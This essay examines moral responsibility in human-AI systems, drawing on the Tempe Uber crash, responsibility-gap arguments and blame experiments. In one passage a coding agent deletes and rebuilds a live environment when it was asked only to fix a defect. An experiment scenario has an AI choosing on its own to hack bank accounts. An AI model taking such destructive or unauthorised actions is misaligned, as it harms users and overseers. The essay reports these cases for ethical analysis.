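# Judging Human-AI Systems as a Whole, and How People Should Use AI

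## The two questions and the terms they need

A human-AI system is the set of people, AI, rules, roles and incentives that together produce a decision or an action. Examples include a hospital ward that sorts its patients with a prediction program, and a test car together with its driver and the company that runs it. When such a system does harm, people judging it morally usually ask which person in it did wrong. They can also ask whether the whole arrangement was acceptable, regardless of who was at fault. That leads to the practical question of when people may hand a task to an AI system at all, and what they owe to others when they do. A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, raises all of these questions.

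### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and cameras in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

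| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; label "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle"; predicted path stays clear of the car | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round | Looking down |
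| 1.2 | Label "bicycle", directly in the car's path; emergency registered, braking held off for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip, against company rules. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react. Vasquez told the investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records contain no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a second phone.

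The software was designed to discard its record of where an object had been each time the label changed, so it could not work out that Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Because Uber feared false alarms, it had made the software wait one second after registering an emergency before braking hard, and had ruled out hard braking where this could only soften a collision and not prevent it. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated how that system would have handled 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. It avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

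Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. About five months before the crash, the division cut the crew of each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at drivers, yet those they watched showed 18 drivers breaking the rule on phone use in less than a year. Uber trained its drivers with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, but its software was not designed to account for jaywalkers.

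Arizona required no permit from companies testing with a person in the car, and set no conditions beyond those for ordinary vehicles. A March 2018 rule required a written statement from companies that tested empty cars, but Uber did not have to file one because Vasquez or a colleague was always on board.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly and failing to plan for their inattention. It also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the state did not supervise testing sufficiently.

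The criminal case was narrower. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. Sheila Polk (2019), the county attorney there, wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and gave no reasons. That removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County. The Canadian radio station CKOM reported in 2020 that Maricopa prosecutors had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and that she had pleaded not guilty. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years.

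### Who did wrong, and what was acceptable

Individual inquiry means asking which person inside a system did wrong and deserves blame. The prosecutor took this approach at the hearing described in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), telling the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." The lawyer for Vasquez, the driver, replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and so a crash was "not a question of if but when".

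The lawyer's premise was that a crash was bound to happen under those working conditions. That is a claim about the arrangement, and its truth doesn't depend on who was driving that night. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, who had no client to defend, agreed that the events were predictable in everything except time and place. The premise therefore belongs to system-level evaluation, which asks whether such an arrangement is morally acceptable, whoever inside it is at fault. The lawyer used it to argue for leniency towards one person, which is fair enough in a courtroom, but finding fault with the system doesn't require excusing the driver. Vasquez may be as blameworthy as a distracted driver can be, and the testing programme may also have been unacceptable.

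How a machine should behave is also a separate question from how people should use it. After the crash, Uber's engineers worked on the machine's behaviour. They changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, allow for people crossing mid-block, and brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

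But everyone expects an unfinished system to fail sometimes, and the NTSB concluded that how dangerous the failures are depends on the safeguards around it. So even someone who takes the machine's faults as given has to decide whether to run it on a public road at 45 mph, at night, with one driver and the factory automatic emergency braking turned off. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. These changes in use would have made the old software less dangerous too.

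The same distinction applies to AI agents that write code. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, was supposed to fix a defect but instead deleted and rebuilt a live environment, and customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that this explanation overlooks a fault in the agent. Both sides have a point, since the agent should not have deleted the environment and people should not have left it able to. However, Amazon's rule that two people must approve changes had never covered AI agents, and a single engineer can hardly be blamed for that failure in how people used the agent.

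### Where the system ends

The boundary of a human-AI system is a choice, and it affects the verdict. If the boundary includes only the car and the driver, the crash looks like the work of a woman who looked up too late and a program that braked too late, and the obvious remedies are a better driver and better code. If it includes Uber, the company also failed, because it had caught 18 of her colleagues being inattentive, so it had every reason to expect the same of her, and it had the cameras to detect it. If it also includes Arizona, no official had ever asked about the company's failings. The boundary could even include the road, where the median beside the crash site had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs that forbade people to cross.

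In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, Frank and Klincewicz ask whether the proper target of ethical analysis is the hardware, the algorithm, the way people use it, or the socio-technical system that includes all of these. They hold that analysts should justify their choice. They also warn that when the target is the whole system, it may be unclear whether the inquiry is still about ethics or has become one about law. Their worry is fair, because an analysis that covers everything doesn't identify who in particular should change what. But an analysis with a narrow target can leave out those with the most power over the result.

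The NTSB in effect used two boundaries. It listed the driver first among the causes of the crash. But its six recommendations for preventing another crash went to the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and none went to drivers.

### Autonomy and automation bias

NHPR called the Uber vehicle a "fully autonomous car". In engineering, "autonomous" means functionally independent. The car could change lanes, turn and stop at traffic lights along a mapped route without anyone directing each step, and AI that carries out tasks this way is autonomous in this sense even if a person supervises it. Kant used "autonomy" to mean a rational being's capacity to give itself the moral law, and so to act on principles it has considered and endorsed. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system has this capacity. They add that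 people who confuse the two senses come to treat "the system acted autonomously" as an explanation, when the phrase only hides human decisions.

The one-second delay before braking supports them. People at Uber, not the car, had weighed a pedestrian's safety against the nuisance of false alarms in advance. Medsker and Virmani go further and claim that what looks like a machine's decision always expresses objectives and limits that people chose. This is less convincing for the labels the software gave objects. Nobody at Uber chose to have it classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. But people did choose to put a system that could make such mistakes on a public road, and to let it discard an object's history whenever it made one.

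Functional autonomy also changes the people who work with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the term more broadly, for relying on automation too little as well as too much. It gives the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the Vincennes's identification because they thought its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

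Vasquez's lapse was a little different, since she had stopped watching rather than accepted a particular output. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer, so they tend to monitor a more reliable system less well. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. It is hard to say how far this excuses her. The NTSB describes her distraction as deliberate and also as a typical effect of complacency, and the programme was already streaming before the car reached a public road.

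### Four verdicts

People arguing about such cases tend to confuse four verdicts: that a person is blameworthy, that an act was wrong, that an arrangement is unjust, and that a use is impermissible. Each can be true without the other three, as the example of a hypothetical clinic shows. The clinic uses an AI system to rank referral letters by urgency, and a nurse checks the ranking.

Suppose the nurse moves a patient down the list out of spite. Unknown to her, the AI had misread a date, and the patient belonged where she put him. She is blameworthy, even though moving him was the right thing to do. Anyone who thinks a bad motive is enough to make an act wrong will need a different example. Now suppose she checks everything carefully, but an undetectable fault in a laboratory machine has put a false result on file, and she approves a ranking that leaves an urgent patient waiting. Approving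 it was wrong, in the sense that the patient should have come first, but she could not have known and deserves no blame.

An arrangement can be unjust even if the ranking is accurate and the staff are conscientious, as when a long-accepted funding formula gives clinics in poor districts half as many appointments. Patients there wait longer for no good reason. This is structural injustice, which is unjust disadvantage that many people produce while acting within accepted rules. Using the AI may still be permissible, since it gets the sickest of those patients to a doctor sooner.

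Finally, suppose that the clinic considers letting the AI reject referrals with no human check, but drops the idea because patients would have no way to contest a mistake. That use would have been impermissible, but nobody did anything wrong, because the clinic never adopted it. Permissibility is a verdict on an option, and people can reach it before anyone acts. If the clinic had gone ahead, its decision would normally have been wrong too, and in real cases the verdicts mostly overlap.

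A conviction for endangerment is a legal finding about one person, not any of the four. It gives some reason to think that Vasquez acted wrongly and deserves blame, but it settles nothing about whether Uber should have been testing cars this way.

### Culpability, answerability, liability and duty

A person is culpable for an act if they deserve blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share at least three conditions for holding someone morally responsible: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could know what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Vasquez seems to meet them. She had time to react, her training had covered the phone rule, and nobody made her look down. It is harder to name anyone else at Uber who meets them. Presumably different people wrote the braking rule, cut the crew and left the recordings unwatched, and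 any one of these might have done no harm without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. They speak of a responsibility gap when a harm warrants blame but nobody meets the conditions for deserving it.

Answerability means owing others an explanation and a justification, whether or not one deserves blame. Uber owed Herzberg's family an account of why the car had no second operator, even if no individual there deserved blame. Uber explained to investigators that using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. This is a weak justification, since the NTSB found that the change had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do. Polk's letter contained no reasoning for the public to assess.

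Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or to a legal duty to compensate, and it need not follow blame. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber, though cleared of criminal liability, had settled with Herzberg's family, which is not an admission of fault. Medsker and Virmani describe a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer C$812, without having to identify an employee who deserved blame. American law deliberately separates some of these inquiries. The NTSB does not assign fault, and a court may not admit its reports as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident.

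Culpability, answerability and liability all concern what has already happened, while a forward-looking duty concerns what someone ought to do next and can fall on people who have done nothing wrong. The NTSB did not count the brick pattern on the median among the causes of the crash, but once officials knew that someone had died there, the city had good reason to replace it with rocks, and it did. Arizona had more to put right, because when the NTSB reported, twenty months after Herzberg's death, the state had suspended Uber's testing but had not changed its requirements, so any other company could still test there as Uber had.

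## Searching for the person at fault

An inquiry into who did wrong can fail for lack of evidence, or because nobody meets the conditions for blame, however much evidence there is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will lead to more and more harms for which nobody meets those conditions. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar case about weapons that choose their own targets.

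### The argument for a gap

Put together, their argument runs as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The people who make a learning machine may be unable to predict or control what it does in use.
3. The people who use it may be unable to do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. There are no other candidates.
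6. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that such machines do.

Some harms don't call for blame, so this is not yet a responsibility gap. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a rover into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Sparrow therefore adds the premise that respect for those killed in war, including enemy soldiers, requires that someone can answer for killing them. He also holds that their relatives are entitled to know who that is and why they did it. He concludes that it is unethical to use a weapon if nobody can typically bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.

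### What makers and users can know

Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and correct it, so she is responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so its maker can only test it and watch what it does. If the system also keeps learning in use by trial and error, it will make mistakes as it learns, and her earlier tests will soon no longer apply. Users lose control too. People normally hold users responsible because users can learn from a manual what the machine will do, but no manual can predict the behavior of a machine that keeps changing.

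One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer is not responsible, since it could neither predict nor prevent this. In a footnote he allows that it might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but he calls that a different point. His whole argument depends on that point, however. The manufacturer can foresee that the lift will sometimes strand people without foreseeing that it will strand this executive today, and blame for exposing others to a risk has never required more than that. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee against errors. He is right that it doesn't, but a manufacturer that knows the error rate still knows what risk it is exposing people to.

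The difficulty is clearer in his medical example, in which a program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places that have no senior pathologist. Its programmer has set it to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Matthias holds that she isn't to blame for a false alarm, and that seems right. But she knew there would be false alarms and chose to accept them, so she had both knowledge and control, and she is blameless because she made a good choice.

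### Whether the machine can take the blame

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, he says, blaming them for its choices is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. It is more reasonable to blame the commanding officer as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable, because an officer who fires artillery also accepts that shells may go astray. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks blaming the officer for the choice becomes unfair.

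That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that whoever deserves blame must be punishable, and that punishment must make its target suffer. An army could destroy a robot or dock its wages, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering in a way that would move anyone to pity or remorse. If it could suffer like that, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

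This argument applies only to a machine with enough autonomy to make the decision instead of the officer, but too little to deserve blame for it. Sparrow thinks child soldiers are in that position and that machines may come to be. He calls this middle range fuzzy at both ends and gives no test for when a machine enters it. He also accepts that the weapons of his day were still comparable to artillery, so on his view the officer was responsible for them. Functional autonomy, which is what engineers mean by the word, makes a machine hard to predict, but that alone does not stop it from being comparable to artillery. Anyone who thinks current AI has only functional autonomy can accept everything Sparrow argues about blaming machines and still blame the officer.

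### Knowingly taking a risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that people can be blamed for harm they could not control when it happened. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he had known that one was possible, weighed that against his wish to drive, and chosen to drive. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car knows that it may hit a cyclist, though neither knows when or where. Because they accept the risk, both are candidates for punishment if the harm occurs.

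Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone responsible. A tourist may know that criminals could rob her on holiday, but she isn't responsible if they do. This example is weak because the robbers are to blame and the tourist risked only her own safety. A careful lorry driver is a better example because he puts other people at risk. He knows that he may one day kill a child who runs into the road, but few people would want to punish him if it happened through no fault of his own. The driver with epilepsy is different because he took a risk he should not have taken. Knowingly taking a risk therefore seems to justify blame only if the risk was unreasonable.

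The same condition limits the comparison with child soldiers, which Sparrow and the chapter both use. Sparrow thinks it is problematic to hold an officer responsible for what a child he sends to fight does, because the officer does not control the child. According to the chapter, the officer is plainly responsible. That is surely right, but arming a child is wrong whatever the child then does, so the comparison carries over to AI only where deploying the AI was already wrong.

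If a company deploys a system whose risks are reasonable and someone dies anyway, there may be nobody to blame, just as with the lorry driver. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) accept this in *The risks of autonomous machines*, arguing that such harms are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average still answers for the wrongs she commits. But this reply assumes that there was a wrong, which Hindriks and Veluwenkamp dispute.

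The Cambridge chapter allows that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. How often that happens depends on how broadly the consequences are described. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, then runs into a child and injures him. Hardly anyone would have predicted the galloping, but it was easy to foresee that a robot moving around a flat might hit a child. The chapter does not settle how broad a description can be before foreseeing the harm is too easy to justify blame. It also treats the user as the most obvious culprit, although a car's owner usually knows far less about its faults than the company that built it.

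### A gap that does no harm

Königs is more optimistic in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022). Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise him as arguing that it is unclear whether and when responsibility gaps occur, and why they would matter morally if they did.

The Cambridge chapter supports the second of these claims by examining the purposes of blame. One purpose is prevention. If a hiring program ignores every letter from a woman, a programmer may be able to correct it, and then punishing someone adds nothing to prevention. Another purpose is to affirm that the victim mattered, which punishment can do, but a funeral can do it too.

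Both points are true, but a repair needs someone with a duty to make it and a reason to hurry, and the threat of blame is one common reason. A funeral honours the dead without acknowledging that anyone wronged them. If someone did, the relatives still lack that acknowledgement, and if nobody did, it is unclear why anyone would speak of a gap.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne makes the related objection that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, makes no sense if it bothers nobody. He is right if a gap is by definition a harm that calls for blame. But Königs could drop the term and ask why a harm should call for blame when nobody deserves it, and Champagne's point about meaning would not answer that question.

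### Too many people to answer

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI does harm, too many people are responsible, in the sense of being answerable for it. He holds that someone is answerable if they caused the harm or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would insult the child's parents. They are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he had taken care. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to satisfy remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow. The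 driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents.

Kiener then describes a self-driving car that speeds up in fog because software Carol designed mistakes a brief gap for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. So must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. None of them can use the others as an excuse, though someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer. If Carol had only built a faulty backup system that never came into play, she would not have to answer for the crash.

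Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold everyone answerable, and arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few, unless someone voluntarily steps forward. The dilemma is probably less severe than he suggests, because collecting explanations is easier than distributing punishments. Accident investigators already take accounts from operators and companies without first deciding who is at fault.

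Whether blame still has a place is a harder question. Kiener leaves room for it when an inquiry finds fault, but doubts that anyone would otherwise need it once people have a fair way of holding each other answerable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke disagree because they think that people most want someone to blame after such a harm. They may be right, but wanting to blame someone is not evidence that anyone deserves it. A better objection to Kiener is that his condition covers only harms of a kind that someone had a duty to guard against, so it does not show that anyone must answer for a wholly new kind of harm. The Cambridge chapter also allows a responsibility gap for such harms.

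### Many hands and the nearest person

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson introduced the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that individual officials could still be responsible for what they had decided together, and that each should be judged on their own contribution. He rejected blaming either whoever is at the top or the group as a whole.

The Cambridge chapter's example of the problem is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, but it is hard to know who was responsible for what, and how far. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible.

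The distinction is useful, but investigators may be unable to tell which case they are dealing with. If ten people each made a small decision that looked reasonable, and investigators find no culprit, they may have missed one or there may not be one. Uber's test programme is an example of this difficulty.

When many people contributed to a failure, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed. Vasquez, the driver in Tempe,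 fits the description only in part. The courts convicted only her, but an attentive driver would have had time to react.

Matthias feared that nobody would be blamed, while Elish fears that someone who doesn't deserve it will be. Both problems can arise in the same case, because a system that nobody has much control over still has an operator to blame. Matthias has come to stress the power of those further away than the operator. He argued in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

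### A formal definition

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define a gap precisely enough to test for it. Their agents act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did, and a logical formula γ is true when the outcome is acceptable. An agent is responsible for an unacceptable outcome if, given the earlier choices, it had an action that would have made γ true whatever the later agents did. For agent i this means that γ is false but the following is true:

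∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here vᵢ is agent i's choice. In words, agent i has some choice that makes the outcome acceptable whatever the later agents choose. A mechanism has a gap if it can produce an unacceptable outcome for which no agent is responsible in this sense.

Their example is clemency. In many US states, a prisoner facing execution is spared only if a clemency board supports the petition and the governor then grants it. Suppose the prisoner is innocent, so only survival is acceptable. Let b = 1 if the board supports the petition and g = 1 if the governor is willing to grant it. Then γ is "b = 1 and g = 1".

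| Board | Governor | Prisoner | Who could have guaranteed survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Grants | Lives | No bad outcome to explain |
| Supports | Refuses | Dies | Governor |
| Opposes | Willing to grant | Dies | Nobody |
| Opposes | Refuses | Dies | Nobody |

The board is never responsible, because even if it supports clemency, the governor can refuse it. The governor can guarantee the person's survival only if the board supports clemency. So whenever the board opposes clemency, an innocent person dies and nobody is responsible.

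This example involves no AI, and both parties could be fully informed. The gap comes from how the rules divide the power to decide. The same can happen when a program screens loan applications and passes the ones it approves to a clerk. She is in the governor's position, since she can stop a bad approval but not a bad rejection. Letting one person decide last does close some gaps. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, three dancers pick costumes, and the rules disqualify them unless Ann's colour matches Bob's or Charles's. Nobody can guarantee a match if all three choose at once, but Ann can if she chooses last, and she alone is then responsible for a mismatch.

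The definition has limits as an account of blame. A board that opposes clemency makes the prisoner's death certain, and it seems odd to clear the board because the governor might have refused anyway. Jiang and Naumov mention another definition, under which agents are responsible if their own action guaranteed the outcome. The clemency procedure has no gap under that definition.

Their definition also has no condition about what people knew, and its result depends on when the model of events starts. When Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, a lorry that could not stop in time ran into him. Under the definition, only the uncle is responsible, because he could have driven on. If the model started earlier, when the lorry driver was deciding how closely to follow, the driver could also have a way to prevent the collision.

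Even with the definition settled, gaps can be hard to find. A table like the one above doubles in length with each extra person making a yes-or-no choice. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is "Π₃-complete" for mechanisms written compactly as formulas. If P is not equal to NP, as a central conjecture of computer science holds, then no efficient method can work for all such mechanisms.

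### How people apportion blame

Experiments can show whom people tend to blame, though not who deserves blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with about 1,800 English speakers. Participants read about a bank team that processed loans and consisted of either two people or one person and an AI system. In the scenario, an audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human, or for one particular human if there were two. Some imagined being that person, and others judged from outside.

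| Study | Participants | Perspective | Score when paired with AI | Score when paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Observer | About 65 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | Observer | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, observer version | 601 in both versions | Observer | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4, self version | | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 |

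In every comparison, participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. The increase was smallest in the first study, where people paired with an AI still took slightly less than half of the responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the shift occurs because people see AI as less autonomous. In their second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of difference between the two kinds of team. But participants reported these perceptions after assigning responsibility, so they may have judged autonomy partly to justify their judgment about blame. The researchers also did not register their plans in advance.

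People judge differently when they know who did what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), UK and US participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When a user told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, the average rating was about 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the average was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. So people were willing to blame a machine, which Sparrow considers a mistake, at least for now.

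Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's instructions averaged about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did the same on a human's instructions. Participants apparently accepted following instructions as an excuse for the AI but not for the human.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found no such difference. In three studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medicine and military decisions, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. The results may differ from Carro and Lagnado's because both parties acted autonomously in these scenarios, whereas Carro and Lagnado's order-following AI did not. Together, the three papers suggest that people blame a machine when they know it made the bad choice, and lean towards blaming the human when they don't know who did.

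How much people blame one party also depends on who else is involved. Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, though the user had done nothing different. They recruited the two groups for separate experiments, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the drop suggests that people treat blame partly as something to divide among the parties, though Kiener argues that it isn't.

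In the loan experiments, participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, so anyone who thought the bank or the software's developer was at fault had no way to record it. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, participants held the user less responsible but hardly changed their view of the AI. An inquiry that considers only the operator and the machine is therefore likely to judge the operator more harshly than one that also considers the developer.

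## Whether the system itself can be a wrongdoer

An inquiry into a harm is fairer if it considers the developer's responsibility, but the system itself may also be to blame. Many philosophers hold that an organisation can itself act wrongly and deserve blame, beyond any blame its members deserve. If they are right, the system is to blame for some harms for which no individual deserves enough blame, provided that it is the kind of thing that can act.

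### Organisations as agents

A group agent is an organised collective with goals and decisions of its own, such as a company, a court or a state. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out a theory of such agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, and List applied it to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He counts something as an agent if it has goals, has beliefs or something like them, and can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with those beliefs.

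His argument that some collectives pass this test starts from social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as maximisers of profit, and political scientists have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two rational players in a game. He argues that if nobody can make sense of a firm's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, that is a provisional reason to think it has them, just as the need for gravity in physics is a reason to believe in gravity. A firm that replaces its whole sales department usually goes on pursuing the same customers, and the firm's goal explains this better than the salespeople's biographies do. So even a very long account of the employees would leave something out, which counts against the sceptic's view that talk of a firm's goals is only shorthand for such an account.

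Many collectives are not agents in their own right. Pedestrians on the same street have no common goal. Workers on strike do have one, but List thinks the only agents there are the individual workers, because acting together is not enough to create a further agent.

Pettit's best-known example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry that capsized in 1987. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, with poor routines for checking and management. Yet the courts gave nobody a penalty that seemed to fit nearly 200 deaths. Several people deserved some blame, but their combined blame seems too little. List counts such a shortfall as a responsibility gap, even though some people are partly to blame, and thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed it.

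It isn't obvious that blame comes in amounts that must add up to the size of the harm. The same careless act can drown two hundred people or nobody. Even if the blame on individuals did fall short, that would not show that the company bears the rest. List himself points out that a hurricane doesn't become blameworthy because it did huge damage for which people bear little responsibility. The company has to meet the conditions for blame itself. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* also reports a doubt about whether the ferry is a good example, because standard cases involve groups with a clear structure. Pettit has another example, a committee, that avoids this doubt.

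### A committee with an AI member

In Pettit's committee example, three members of an employee-owned firm decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. They vote separately on three issues, and the cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes to each. Every member says no to at least one issue and so opposes the cut. But each issue gets a majority yes vote, and the firm cuts pay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

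It can arise with only two issues, and one of the members can be an AI. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, and an AI model decide whether a hospital patient can go home. Under the hospital's rule, she goes home if a majority finds her medically stable and a majority finds that she has enough care at home.

| | Is she stable? | Enough care at home? | Should she go home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
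| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of members | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee, under the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee sends her home, although both doctors think she should stay and only the AI favours discharge. Suppose there is in fact nobody to look after her, and she dies. Ana can point out that she was right about the care, and Ben that he was against the discharge.

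A direct vote on the discharge would have kept the patient in hospital. But the committee's judgments would then have been inconsistent: she was stable, she had enough care, stability and care were sufficient for discharge, and she could not go. A body that has to give reasons to patients and courts can't work that way for long. If it wants its verdicts to follow from its reasons, it must accept that they will sometimes differ from what most of its members think. List cites formal results showing that the problem is general, and that in extreme cases a group can hold a view that none of its members holds.

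So the members' verdicts on a question don't determine the committee's verdict on it. If Ben had found the patient stable but doubted her care at home, as Ana did, both doctors would still have opposed the discharge and the AI would still have favoured it, but the committee would have kept her in.

Six votes and a rule determine everything the committee does, so the example doesn't show that it is something beyond its parts and their arrangement. The arithmetic doesn't make the committee an agent either, because the result would be the same if a clerk tallied questionnaires from three strangers. The example also doesn't clear the members of blame. Ben said that there was enough care at home, and if he said so without checking, he may deserve blame for that. Either doctor could have blocked the discharge by changing a single yes to a no, though only by misstating what they believed. The managers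 who wrote the rule could have given each doctor a veto.

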